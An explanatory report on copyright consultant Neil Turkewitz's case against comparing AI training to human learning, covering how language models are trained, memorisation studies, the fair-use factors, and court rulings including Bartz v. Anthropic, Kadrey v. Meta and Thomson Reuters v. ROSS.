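# Neil Turkewitz's case against comparing AI training to human learning

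## Neil Turkewitz and the claim that AI learns as people do

Neil Turkewitz, a copyright policy consultant and former recording-industry executive, rejects one of the most common defences of AI companies, the human-learning analogy. According to this analogy, AI models learn from books, pictures and songs much as people do. Since people don't need permission to learn from what they read, see or hear, the argument goes, companies don't need it to train their models on copyrighted work. AI training is the process of adjusting a model's numerical settings so that it better predicts the works in a dataset.

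Walled Culture reported in *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI's training of LLMs* (2026) that nearly 200 lawsuits had raised the question. It also reported that the US government had sided with OpenAI in a leading case, arguing that the company's training of language models is fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying.

Turkewitz comes to the dispute from the rights holders' side. As executive vice president for international affairs at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body of the US record companies, Turkewitz worked with governments on copyright enforcement and market access. *Neil Turkewitz*, a profile by the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, also lists a term as vice chairman of the committee that advises the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative on intellectual property. Turkewitz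 took part in negotiations surrounding TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and in the development of the 1996 WIPO Internet Treaties, which extended copyright to digital networks. Turkewitz once worked for the center as senior policy counsel and is now listed there as a policy advisor. Turkewitz also runs a consulting firm and belongs to the Artist Rights Alliance, which campaigns for musicians.

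TRIPS allows exceptions to copyright only in special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner's interests. Someone with Turkewitz's background in treaty work is likely to ask how narrow any proposed exception is, and the human-learning analogy, if it works, would justify a very wide one.

A search of agency filings, articles, panels and interviews found no text in which Turkewitz sets out the whole rebuttal, though many dockets were left unopened. It did find short posts by Turkewitz on the social network Bluesky from October 2025. The USPTO's *Federal register notices* lists the people and groups that answered a 2019 US request for comments on AI and intellectual property. Turkewitz is not among them, though the RIAA answered jointly with a music publishers' association. Most of the objections are therefore on record from other people.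 The fullest single statement is *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd*, in which the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, collects the views of judges, scholars and artists.

### How AI training works

Training a language model takes four steps. Engineers first collect copies of web pages, books, articles and computer code. In *Fair Learning*, the legal scholars Lemley and Casey (2021) point out that building a training set of millions of examples almost always means first copying many more millions of works, almost all of them under copyright.

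Next, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. A common word may be a single token, while an unusual surname may take three or four.

The model then takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one by assigning a probability to every token that could follow. At first these probabilities are close to random.

Finally, the training program compares the prediction with the token that came next in the work and adjusts the model's settings to make that token slightly more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true next token. A probability of 2 percent gives an error of about 3.9, and raising it to 3 percent lowers the error to about 3.5. The program repeats these steps across the whole dataset, adjusting billions of settings, until the average error stops falling by much.

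Many image models instead predict the random noise that the program has added to a picture, but the loop of predicting and adjusting is the same.

Training cannot start without copies, and it rewards better guesses at the author's actual next word, whether or not the model develops anything like understanding. How much of any particular work remains in the model's finished settings is a separate question. Sometimes a model retains a passage closely enough to reproduce it, which is known as memorisation.

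### The four factors of fair use

Copyright gives an owner control over copying, so a developer who copies without a licence needs a defence. In the United States that defence is usually fair use, and judges weigh four factors set out in section 107 of the Copyright Act.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. This factor tends to favor transformative uses, which give the copied material a new purpose or character. The second is the nature of the copied work, since novels and songs get stronger protection than collections of facts. The third is how much of the work the defendant took and how important that part was. The fourth is the effect of the use on the work's market or value.

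No single factor automatically settles a case. The human-learning analogy matters most under the first factor, where it suggests that the developer copied for the same innocent purpose as a reader. It is much less relevant to the fourth, because a judge could accept that training is a kind of learning and still want to know how it affects sales.

### The analogy as an argument

People usually offer the analogy in a sentence or two, which makes it hard to see what it assumes. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

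1. People may learn from copyrighted works without permission.
2. AI training is like human learning in every way that matters to whether permission is needed.
3. Cases that are alike in every way that matters deserve like treatment.
4. So AI training needs no permission.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts its premises has to accept its conclusion. But the premise about likeness is demanding, because a critic can refute it by finding a single difference between a model and a brain that is big enough to change the answer. Differences that nobody thinks matter to copyright, such as a model running on silicon, do not count against it.

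Turkewitz could be right about the analogy and the AI companies could still win on fair use, because training can be defended on other grounds. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, for instance, treats technological progress as equal in weight to creative progress under the constitutional clause that authorises copyright, and argues that courts should count both. That position doesn't depend on comparing AI with people.

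### The defenders

*Fair Learning*, published before ChatGPT existed, is the early legal statement of the claim and is more careful than the slogan that followed. Lemley and Casey acknowledge the copying but defend it on the basis of its purpose. Copyright protects an author's expression and leaves facts, ideas and methods free to use. If a developer copies works only to get at those unprotected parts, they argue, the first fair use factor should presumptively favour the developer. For example, a self-driving car must be trained to recognise stop signs, and the artistry of the photographs is irrelevant to that purpose.

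They also argue that a training set may contain works from so many owners that nobody could license them all, so requiring permission would prevent the training and still leave the owners unpaid. This practical argument has held up less well, because news publishers and record companies have since signed licensing deals with AI developers. Those deals show that some licensing is feasible, but not that a developer could license the open web.

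People who cite the principle also tend to forget that Lemley and Casey consider the case much tougher when a developer trains a system in order to copy expression, for example to write songs in the manner of a particular singer. Many of the products now in court are arguably of that kind. Lemley and Casey's reasoning fits a model that sorts photographs better than one that generates pictures for sale, so it doesn't support premise 2 in every case.

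Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, states the analogy with fewer reservations. It says that all humans train on the accumulated work of other humans, and that AI, which may train on "just a larger set of past works", should face similar rules, "no more and no different". The firm also claims that a model, like the human brain, keeps abstractions drawn from many works and does not store parts of any one of them.

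Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, stands to gain if training needs no licence, and the Copyright Alliance's members stand to gain if it does, which is a reason to check the claims of both. The copyright lawyer Charlesworth (2025) argues that AI machines neither learn nor reason as humans do, and that training stores the works developers feed into it. Her account of storage and Khosla Ventures' cannot both be right, and evidence of memorisation bears on which is. But it is easy to give too much weight to how models store information. Even if they stored it in the same way as brains, a developer would still have copied millions of works to train them. Lemley and Casey's argument depends on the purpose of the copying, so it would be unaffected if brains and models had nothing in common.

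A later lay defence, the blogger giovanh's *Why training AI can't be IP theft* (2025), concedes more. It agrees that owners would love production without workers, and that replacing human creative work wholesale would be disastrous for art and society. The blogger thinks this fear is justified, but that it is a mistake to turn it into a claim that training infringes copyright, which giovanh calls reactionary and dangerous. This is probably the most interesting position on the defenders' side, because it separates the question of whether AI harms artists from the question of whether copyright is the right tool against the harm, which both camps treat as one. Anyone who objects to training because artists lose work has to answer both questions.

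### Which premise each objection attacks

Turkewitz and others who share his view raise five main objections to the analogy: that training copies works, that it does so on a vast scale, that its purpose is commercial, that its products replace the originals, and that talk of "learning" is rhetoric. These objections do not all address the same part of the argument.

The charge of rhetoric is aimed at the argument's wording more than at any premise. *There Is No 'Right to Train'*, published on the artists' rights blog The Trichordist, summarizes the analogy as saying that humans can read a book and learn from it, so a machine should be able to "learn" from the same book. The whole complaint is in the quotation marks around the second "learn". If the word means understanding and remembering when it applies to a reader, but reducing a prediction error when it applies to a model, then the short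 version of the argument relies on a double meaning. The numbered version avoids this problem because it openly claims a likeness and has to defend it. So if the charge succeeds, it defeats the short version but does not show that the likeness is absent.

The Copyright Alliance disputes premise 1. It points out that the Copyright Act has no general exception for learning and that students and teachers pay for their books. The U.S. Copyright Office opened a study of AI and copyright with *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), and in the report that followed it rejected the analogy partly for this reason. The Office observed that a student could not rely on fair use to copy every book in the library. Section 107 lists teaching, scholarship and research as examples of purposes that can be fair, but such a purpose is not enough on its own to make a use fair.

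This does not refute the premise as written. The student in the example does wrong by copying the library, but would do nothing wrong by reading it. Copyright gives owners control over copying, distributing, performing and adapting their works, but not over reading them. People can learn without permission because ordinary learning seldom involves making a copy. Premise 1 is therefore true, but for a reason that makes it harder to extend to training.

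The point about payment is weaker. As the Copyright Alliance notes, people buy books and concert tickets, sit through advertisements and support libraries through taxes. But that money pays for access, and nobody sells a licence to be influenced. The objection applies to a developer who downloads books from a pirate site, but much less to one who buys a copy of each book and then trains on it.

The University of Akron's *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?* uses premise 3, that like cases deserve like treatment, to argue against letting AI companies copy nearly everything without paying. If people and AI deserve the same rules and AI companies may do this, then so may everyone else, and nobody would ever again have to pay for a film, a book or a song. Since that would destroy copyright, the post concludes that neither people nor AI should get such an exemption. This argument works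 against anyone who says that machines should simply have the rights that people have, but not against Lemley and Casey. They would excuse copying that serves to extract facts and ideas, whereas a person who downloads a film to watch it wants the expression.

The remaining four objections are to premise 2, the claim that AI training is like human learning. Commercial purpose is the weakest of them on its own, because people also study to earn a living, and no one charges a session guitarist a licence fee for that reason. It is stronger when combined with substitution, the loss of demand for a work because buyers take something else in its place. Substitution is unusual because it also matters outside the analogy. Market harm is the fourth fair use factor, and a court must consider it even if training is exactly like learning.

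The objection about scale is to the word "just" in Khosla Ventures' phrase "just a larger set". Anyone defending the phrase has to hold that a difference of degree, however large, never becomes a difference in kind. That assumption often doesn't hold in law. The Copyright Alliance quotes the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, who accepts that an art student may make private sketches after Velázquez but rejects the comparison with machines that copy on a massive scale.

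AI training requires copying, which is the most literal objection to the comparison and the hardest to evade. A person who reads a novel in a library leaves with an imperfect memory of it and no copy, while a developer needs a copy before training can begin. Lemley and Casey concede this at the outset. They disagree with the Copyright Alliance about whether the copy should count against a developer who makes it only to train a model.

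## Copying and scale

A developer may copy the same novel many times before anyone uses the finished model. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a suit by thirteen authors in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Vince Chhabria found that Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of the authors' copyrighted books to train its Llama language models. Meta did not dispute that the authors had a basic case for infringement of their right to control copying, but argued that the copying was fair use.

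The fullest versions of the objections about copying and scale are in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) and law professor Robert Brauneis's *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (2024), rather than in Turkewitz's own writing.

### Where training makes copies

A developer makes the first copies when it downloads works and sorts them into a dataset. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks this step clearly involves the owner's right to control reproduction, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use Amid Major Leadership Shakeup* (2025). The training program then makes many more copies as it works through the dataset. The finished model may also contain a copy. According to Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Issues Part 3 Pre-Publication Report on Generative AI*, the Office considers that a model's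 settings can infringe if they have memorised a work. Deleting the dataset afterwards doesn't change the infringement analysis, according to Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

A reader makes none of these copies. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in fixed form, and nobody counts a memory as one. *Is "Machine Learning" Copying or Reading?*, a post that the pro-copyright blog The Illusion of More published before the current lawsuits, considers a reader with perfect recall. That reader could recite a whole book and still would not have infringed by reading it, but typing the book out from memory and making it available could infringe.

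The same post, written from the owners' side, concedes that a machine is arguably like a reader if it keeps no intact copies or even large sections. This concession covers only what remains in the machine after training, and someone still had to assemble the books first.

The Copyright Office doesn't make that concession. "Humans retain only imperfect impressions of the works they have experienced," it wrote in May 2025, and their personalities, histories and memories shape what they retain. Training involves perfect copies that a machine can analyse almost instantly, and it produces a model that can create at superhuman speed and scale. The Office regards these differences as material to copyright.

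This comparison is slightly off because it matches what a person retains after reading with what a developer has before training. A file in the dataset corresponds to the book on the reader's shelf, which is also a perfect copy, and the model's parameters correspond to the reader's memory.

The developer made its own copy of the work in the file, whereas a publisher printed the reader's book and somebody paid for it. The developer therefore needs a defence that the reader doesn't, but this difference has nothing to do with how minds work. How the model's settings compare with the reader's memory depends on how much the finished model retains, which researchers can measure.

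### How much a model retains

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with downloadable weights. Mark Lemley also co-wrote *Fair Learning*. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages across a whole training set, but courts decide whether someone has infringed a particular work, so the team measured memorisation book by book.

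They took 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They chose 100 at random and picked the rest deliberately, to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They then moved through each book about ten characters at a time, taking a passage of 100 tokens at each step. They gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly:

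p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each term is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The product shrinks quickly, so a model that gave every token a 90 percent chance would reproduce the 50-token passage only about 0.5 percent of the time. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token. A model that merely writes good English would almost never average that high over 50 tokens in a row.

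To check this, the team ran the same test on books the models could not have memorised. Llama models showed nothing above the threshold for four books published after their training, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, completed only passages found all over the internet, such as verses from the King James Bible.

The table shows the share of two books that each model could reproduce, in 50-token pieces, with a probability of at least 1 percent or at least 50 percent. The books are the famous *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta.

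| Model | Book | Probability of 1% or more | Probability of 50% or more |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*, and the researchers got it to produce nearly the whole of *Harry Potter* from the opening words, which no ordinary reader can do. On average, though, the model had memorised only about 0.6 percent of Books3 passages. For most of the 200 books, less than 2 percent of the text passed the 0.1 percent threshold, although for many it was more than 10 percent. Because the team picked half the sample by hand, these results don't show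 what share of all books a model memorises.

Memorisation also occurs in commercial systems. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting thousands of words of *Harry Potter*, nearly verbatim, from all four commercial models tested. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so the figures may not apply to them.

Khosla Ventures' claim that models keep only abstractions is therefore false for some books. The opposite claim, that a model stores everything it was trained on, is wrong about most books. A model seems to keep less of a typical book's exact wording than a devoted reader would.

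Evidence of memorisation therefore helps some authors more than others. In Kadrey's case, Meta's expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to draw out training text. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60 percent of tests with the model most prone to reproducing the books. Cooper and colleagues think their results weaken the developers' account of fair use but also make class actions harder, since a model may contain one author's book and hardly any of another's.

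### Copies that nobody reads

If models retain little of the exact wording of most books, the copying objection has to rest mainly on the copies made before and during training. Defenders reply that these copies are incidental, because they are stored on servers where no one reads them and are used only to extract unprotected facts and patterns. *Fair Learning* would treat copying for that purpose as fair use.

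Bracha, a law professor at the University of Texas, goes further and argues that copying strictly for training doesn't infringe, so courts don't need to consider fair use. On this view, copyright concerns the value people get from a work's expression, and making a copy whose expression nobody will ever consume is an "irrelevant physical fact". The argument has some force, since a warehouse of novels that no one opens doesn't in itself take any readers away from the novelists.

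The U.S. Copyright Office rejects the idea that training is "non-expressive". Developers train language models on examples that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the models absorb how authors select and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which the Office calls the essence of linguistic expression. Meta's conduct fits that description. One employee called books the best resource they could think of, and one of Meta's experts valued them for their length and consistent style and structure.

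Wanting well-arranged words in general is different from wanting a particular author's arrangement of them. When the authors complained that Llama could imitate their writing, Judge Chhabria pointed out that copyright doesn't protect style.

Brauneis thinks that the dispute persists partly because people use "expression" in three senses:

- It can mean the words, images or sounds that make up a work. Training uses expression in this sense, and so does human learning.
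- It can mean the kind of taking that makes a new work an infringing imitation. Training rarely involves this, but neither does human learning, so a rule that excused training on this ground would have to excuse all learning.
- It can mean what an audience feels. Machines feel nothing and people do, but Brauneis denies that this should help developers, because copyright protects the educational value of works as well as their entertainment value.

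Bracha's argument seems to need something close to the sense about audiences. A student who copies a library reads the books, but a training program doesn't experience them. So the disagreement is about whether a use should be free because nobody experiences the work, and no fact about training can settle that. Bracha's reply applies only to copying strictly for training, and not to a model that has memorised a book and can produce it for users, because somebody could then read the result.

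### No blanket immunity for people

Brauneis also compares the freedom developers want with the freedom people have. Human authors have no blanket immunity when they learn from copyrighted works, even though their own work is seldom substantially similar to what they studied. They rely instead on a patchwork of rules. Fair use covers some copying, and the first sale doctrine, which lets the owner of a lawful copy lend or resell it, supports libraries and second-hand bookshops. Authors still pay, directly or indirectly, for most of the works they learn from.

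Brauneis sets memorisation aside and assumes a commercial model that never produces anything substantially similar to its training works. He also expects verbatim output to become rarer, and cites a 2023 test of image generators in which 175 million targeted attempts yielded 94 near-identical pictures. If the argument works, developers can't answer it by fixing memorisation.

A defender can accept all this and still improve the analogy by arguing that machines have to copy to do anything comparable to reading, so courts should use fair use to give them the freedom readers already have. This version avoids the problem of the student in the library because the defender is asking for a freedom to read and treating copying as the machine's way of reading.

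Brauneis gives two reasons for doubting that training is equivalent to reading. The first is that a machine has no reactions to a work and so can't remember them or act on them. This is in slight tension with the claim that feeling should make no difference to whether a use is expressive, but the two are compatible, since a lack of feeling could make a machine unlike a reader without excusing its developer. The second reason, which is the most careful form of the scale objection, is that training probably exceeds the human limitations on which the structure of copyright rests.

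### Forty thousand lifetimes of reading

Training goes far beyond those limitations, as a rough calculation (not Turkewitz's) shows. Someone who reads a book a week for 60 years finishes about 3,100 books, or about 280 million words if each book has 90,000. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 11 trillion words if a token averages three-quarters of a word. A person would need some 40,000 lifetimes to read that much.

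The figure of 15 trillion tokens is an assumption. The University of Akron post says only that a capable model needs trillions of tokens, but even one trillion would amount to about 2,700 lifetimes.

A difference of degree can change what is permitted. Suppose a town lets anyone pick fruit in a public orchard. The rule works because people can carry only so much, so the town could reasonably refuse to extend it to a harvesting machine, even though the machine also just picks fruit. Brauneis similarly argues that lawmakers could leave reading free partly because human readers are slow and forgetful, so we can infer little from that about what they would have allowed a machine to do.

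But training doesn't leave fewer books for everyone else, the way a harvesting machine leaves less fruit. The amount of text that goes in does no harm by itself, so if 40,000 lifetimes of reading are worse than one, there must be another reason. It could be that the developer didn't pay for access, in which case the amount owed grows with the number of books, or it could be what the model produces afterwards.

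The fair use test gives little weight to the number of works copied. Courts apply its third factor, how much of a work was used, to each work separately, so the result is the same whether the defendant copied one novel or a million. In 2015 a federal appeals court found that Google's scanning of millions of whole books for a search tool was fair use because the tool had a different purpose from the books.

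A larger dataset also makes each work matter less. A 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens, or one part in 125 million of the dataset in the illustration. A developer can say that it hardly needed that novel, but the novelist can answer that the same is true of every novel in the dataset, which would leave nobody with a claim. So counting one work at a time, as copyright does, may be a poor way to judge a use that depends on millions of them. That seems to me the best reason to take scale seriously, though it is more an argument for changing the law than an interpretation of current law.

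### "This is not how a human reads a book"

The Copyright Alliance quotes this sentence against the human-learning analogy, but the sentence helped Meta in the ruling it comes from, *Kadrey*. In that ruling, on 25 June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the fair use question in Meta's favour.

In that case, the comparison between training and reading came from law professors supporting the authors. They argued that if a model takes in a book much as a person does, Meta used the books for their ordinary purpose, and its use was not transformative. Judge Chhabria rejected the argument, partly because a person doesn't read by predicting a missing word, checking the answer and repeating the exercise billions or trillions of times. He found Meta's use highly transformative.

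The Copyright Alliance, which filed a brief for the authors, also describes the judge as saying in the ruling that the model ingests text for its "expressive value". The judge actually wrote that it ingests text to learn statistical patterns, which is much closer to how the developers describe training.

Critics of the analogy should be careful when they point to differences between models and readers, because the less training looks like human reading, the easier it is for a developer to argue that training has a new purpose.

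Scale helped Meta on the first factor as well. Judge Chhabria compared the company with a professor who copies a book for one student, and noted that anyone can use Meta's tool to create new work. Its copying could therefore "exponentially multiply creative expression" in a way that teaching individuals doesn't. When the judge considered the effect on authors' sales, the same capacity to produce new work became the main argument against the AI companies.

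## Commercial purpose and competition with the people copied

A student who learns to write from other people's novels becomes one more novelist, while a company that trains a model on those novels owns a product that can write for millions of customers and compete with every author it copied. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, resigned from Stability AI in 2023 because the company treated training on unlicensed work as fair use. He objected that the resulting models can compete with the works they were trained on. No comparable statement by Turkewitz turned up, so this report attributes the objection to Newton-Rex and, in its legal form, to Judge Chhabria.

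Turkewitz's objection is partly about profit and partly about competition. Meta expected its generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, according to the *Kadrey* ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Chhabria considered this relevant, but not enough to decide the first fair use factor against Meta. He added that a profit motive could matter a great deal if the copying also harmed the market for the books.

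Ownership separates models from people less cleanly than the objection suggests, and the cost of each new competitor is a bigger difference. A publisher could hire a hundred writers, buy them a shelf of romance novels to study, and own everything they wrote for it. Other romance novelists would have no claim. But the publisher would have to pay a hundred salaries, and if each writer took six months over a novel, they would finish 200 a year. A model that took an hour over a draft would produce about 8,800 a year, and its owner could run thousands of copies of it at once. These figures are invented, and most of the drafts might be unreadable, but they illustrate the difference in cost.

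### Three kinds of harm

Competition can cost an author money in three ways, and people who argue about AI often run them together.

Direct substitution happens when a model gives users the work itself, or something close enough to infringe, so they don't need to buy it. This would also count against a human learner, such as someone who typed out a novel from memory and sold it.

Market dilution is harm from a large number of competing works that do not copy the original. For example, a reader buys an AI-written spy novel instead of a human-written one. Human learners also cause this harm whenever they publish, and nobody blames them for it.

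The last is the loss of licence fees that a developer might have paid for permission to train. Human learners don't pay such fees.

Only direct substitution, then, would count against a person, and the same rule already applies to AI companies. Someone who wants to treat AI training more harshly than human learning has to rely on dilution or licence fees, and explain why a loss the law ignores when people cause it should matter when a model does.

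### Two judges and the schoolchildren

Two judges of the federal court for the Northern District of California took up that question in June 2025. On 23 June, Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a suit by three authors over the training of Anthropic's Claude models. Judge Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey* two days later. Both found the training to be fair use, but they disagreed about dilution.

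| Harm | Would it count against a human learner? | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct substitution | Yes | The authors alleged no infringing output | Llama could not produce enough of the books to matter |
| Market dilution | No | Does not count | Counts, but the authors had no evidence of it |
| Lost licence fees | No | Do not count | Do not count |

In *Bartz*, the authors themselves argued that training Claude's models on their books was like using the books to teach a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Judge Alsup replied that authors can't forbid anyone to learn from their books. People may have to pay to get a text, he wrote, but charging them each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing would be unthinkable. Turkewitz supports the authors' side, but they put the analogy he rejects before the judge, and it contributed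 to their loss.

The authors also predicted that Claude would cause an explosion of competing works. Judge Alsup assumed they were right, but wrote that their complaint was no different from complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". In his view, the Copyright Act does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

The well-known comparison to schoolchildren illustrates the rule that competition from new, non-infringing works never counts as harm, but it gives little reason to accept that rule. Under the rule, it makes no difference whether children or machines write the works, or how many there are.

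Judge Chhabria rejected both the rule and the comparison, which he called an "inapt analogy". He argued that using books to teach children to write is nothing like using them to build a product with which one person can generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. Courts have rarely had reason to care about indirect competition, since an ordinary imitator adds one book to the market and does little damage, but a model could add millions.

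This answer is incomplete, because schoolchildren collectively grow up to write nearly all the books that compete with an established novelist's. Under the fourth factor, courts consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, and teaching children to write is already very widespread. The volume of competing books therefore can't alone explain why teaching children to write is harmless.

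Judge Chhabria's opinion offers a better reason, though he doesn't put it in quite these terms. He writes that copyright law's main purpose is to preserve the incentive for human beings to create. That incentive is meant for new novelists too, so the law has no reason to protect older novelists from them. A model needs no such incentive, and it may weaken the incentive for everyone who does. Judge Alsup, by contrast, thinks the Act is meant to advance original works, not to protect authors from competition. The two judges' disagreement about the comparison to schoolchildren is largely about whether copyright should aim for more works or for more people writing them.

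Even on Judge Chhabria's view, AI would harm some writers more than others. He doubted that AI-written books would take many sales from Agatha Christie, but thought they could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He expected more damage to news, gardening guides and typical romance or spy novels than to memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. An objection based on competition with *every* author copied is therefore too broad.

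### Why both companies won

Anthropic won on training because Judge Alsup found the use extremely transformative and because no infringing output reached the public. He assumed that the models had memorised the authors' books, but Anthropic used software to filter the models' outputs before they reached users. He said the case would have been different if those outputs had been infringing.

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and Judge Alsup held that keeping them as a permanent library was not fair use because they displaced sales "copy for copy". Anthropic later settled for around $1.5 billion, an agreement that covers only past liability for pirated works, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. The company also bought millions of print books, cut them up and scanned them, which Judge Alsup held was fair use.

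Meta won because the thirteen authors lacked evidence. They had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for judgment. One of their experts briefly cited reports of AI-generated books flooding Amazon, but Judge Chhabria still didn't know whether Llama could write such books, whether they competed with these particular authors' books, how many sales they took, or how much Meta's training on copyrighted books had increased the threat.

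The last question is the hardest, and it sets a demanding test. Judge Chhabria did not want to compare the market with one in which language models don't exist. The right comparison, he wrote, is with a world where developers didn't train them on copyrighted books:

harm from the copying = sales lost to models trained on copyrighted books − sales lost to models trained without them

Suppose AI-written competitors cut a novelist's sales by 20 percent, and competitors from a model trained only on out-of-copyright books would have cut them by 15 percent. The copying would then account for only 5 of the 20 points. An author could therefore lose their livelihood to AI and still have only a small claim against the company that copied the book. Judge Chhabria expected the difference between the two kinds of model to be substantial, however, because the record showed that books make models more creative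 and better at long texts. Meta's insistence that whole books were valuable for training counted against it on this point.

He acknowledged that Meta's win was limited. The ruling binds only those thirteen authors, and he wrote that training without permission will be illegal in many circumstances. But that statement did not decide the case, and other courts are free to ignore it.

### Licence fees

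The two judges agreed that losing fees for training licences does not count as market harm. Judge Alsup assumed that a market for such licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it. Judge Chhabria explained that counting the fees would be circular, because anyone who copies without a licence deprives the owner of the fee for that licence. If that loss were enough to show harm, owners could show it in every case, including those where the law requires no licence.

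Another court had already reached the opposite conclusion. In Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence, a trial judge held that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough to count against fair use (Ballard Spahr, 2025).

The court records give mixed evidence on whether developers could pay, which is a separate question from whether they must. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. The company found that individual authors, not publishers, generally held the rights to license books for training, and only one publisher offered a price. Anthropic sent an email or two to major publishers and let the conversations lapse. Judge Alsup thought it might have reached agreements if it had continued them. Judge Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse rulings would stop the technology, reasoning that companies expecting large revenues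 from it would find a way to pay.

Sag (2026), a law professor, is less hopeful in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*. Sag accepts that developers can license a few concentrated collections, such as Reddit's, but argues that the widely reported deals cover a tiny fraction of the material needed to train a leading model. This argument is a weaker excuse for not licensing books, because their authors are usually easy to identify.

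### A product built to replace its source

The objection about competition succeeded in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. ROSS, a legal research start-up, wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judge's opinion. ROSS trained its search engine on about 25,000 memos that a contractor wrote for it. Each memo paired a legal question, often taken from a Westlaw headnote, with passages that answered it well or badly.

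On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that ROSS had not made fair use of the headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, described the dispute as an ordinary copyright case. ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aspired to compete directly with Westlaw. It ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

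A law graduate could have studied the same headnotes for years, learned to recognise a relevant passage, and taken that skill to a rival without writing anything down. ROSS's contractors, however, put the headnotes' wording into the training material, and the trial judge found it beyond reasonable dispute that they had copied 2,243 headnotes.

ROSS's search engine gave its users passages from a bank of about ten million judicial opinions, which nobody owns, and nothing that belonged to Thomson Reuters. So a company can lose on fair use even when its finished product displays none of the copied work, if the product is meant to replace what it copied. This strengthens Newton-Rex's side of the argument.

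It is uncertain how far the ROSS decision extends to chatbots and song generators. Judge Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS's system was not generative and created no new expression, and Judge Alsup had already distinguished the trial ruling on the same ground. A general chatbot also has many uses besides replacing novels. But Judge Chhabria suggested in a footnote to *Kadrey* that training could be less transformative if the developer designed the model to produce works that compete with the originals. A model sold mainly for making songs fits that description better than one that also edits emails and translates letters.

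Lawyers expect other courts to test the ruling's reach almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Responses have been predictable. The Copyright Alliance published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use.

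### The right to compete

Edward Lee, a law professor, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief for Meta in *Kadrey*, reply that copyright does not protect authors from new, non-infringing competition. The US Justice Department took the same position on 1 September 2026, when it filed a statement supporting fair use in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the department called dilution a "deeply flawed" theory, arguing that courts should judge a model's outputs separately from its training and that new works in the same genre as the training works do not cause the kind of harm that the fourth factor covers.

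The first reason seems one-sided. The Department describes training as highly transformative because the resulting tools can produce outputs such as an edited email, a translated excerpt or a skit. If these outputs count in favour of training, it is hard to see why the sales they take from authors should be left out. Judging outputs separately would not address that harm, because nobody can sue over an output that doesn't infringe copyright.

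The second reason is stronger. Suppose a student illegally photocopies a novel, learns from it, and ten years later publishes a better one. The original author has lost the price of a book. Few people would also count the sales lost to the student's novel, even though the photocopy helped to produce it. Sag similarly argues that copyright protects expression and does not protect markets from competition. Sag had an interest in the question, having filed a brief with a similar argument in the ROSS appeal.

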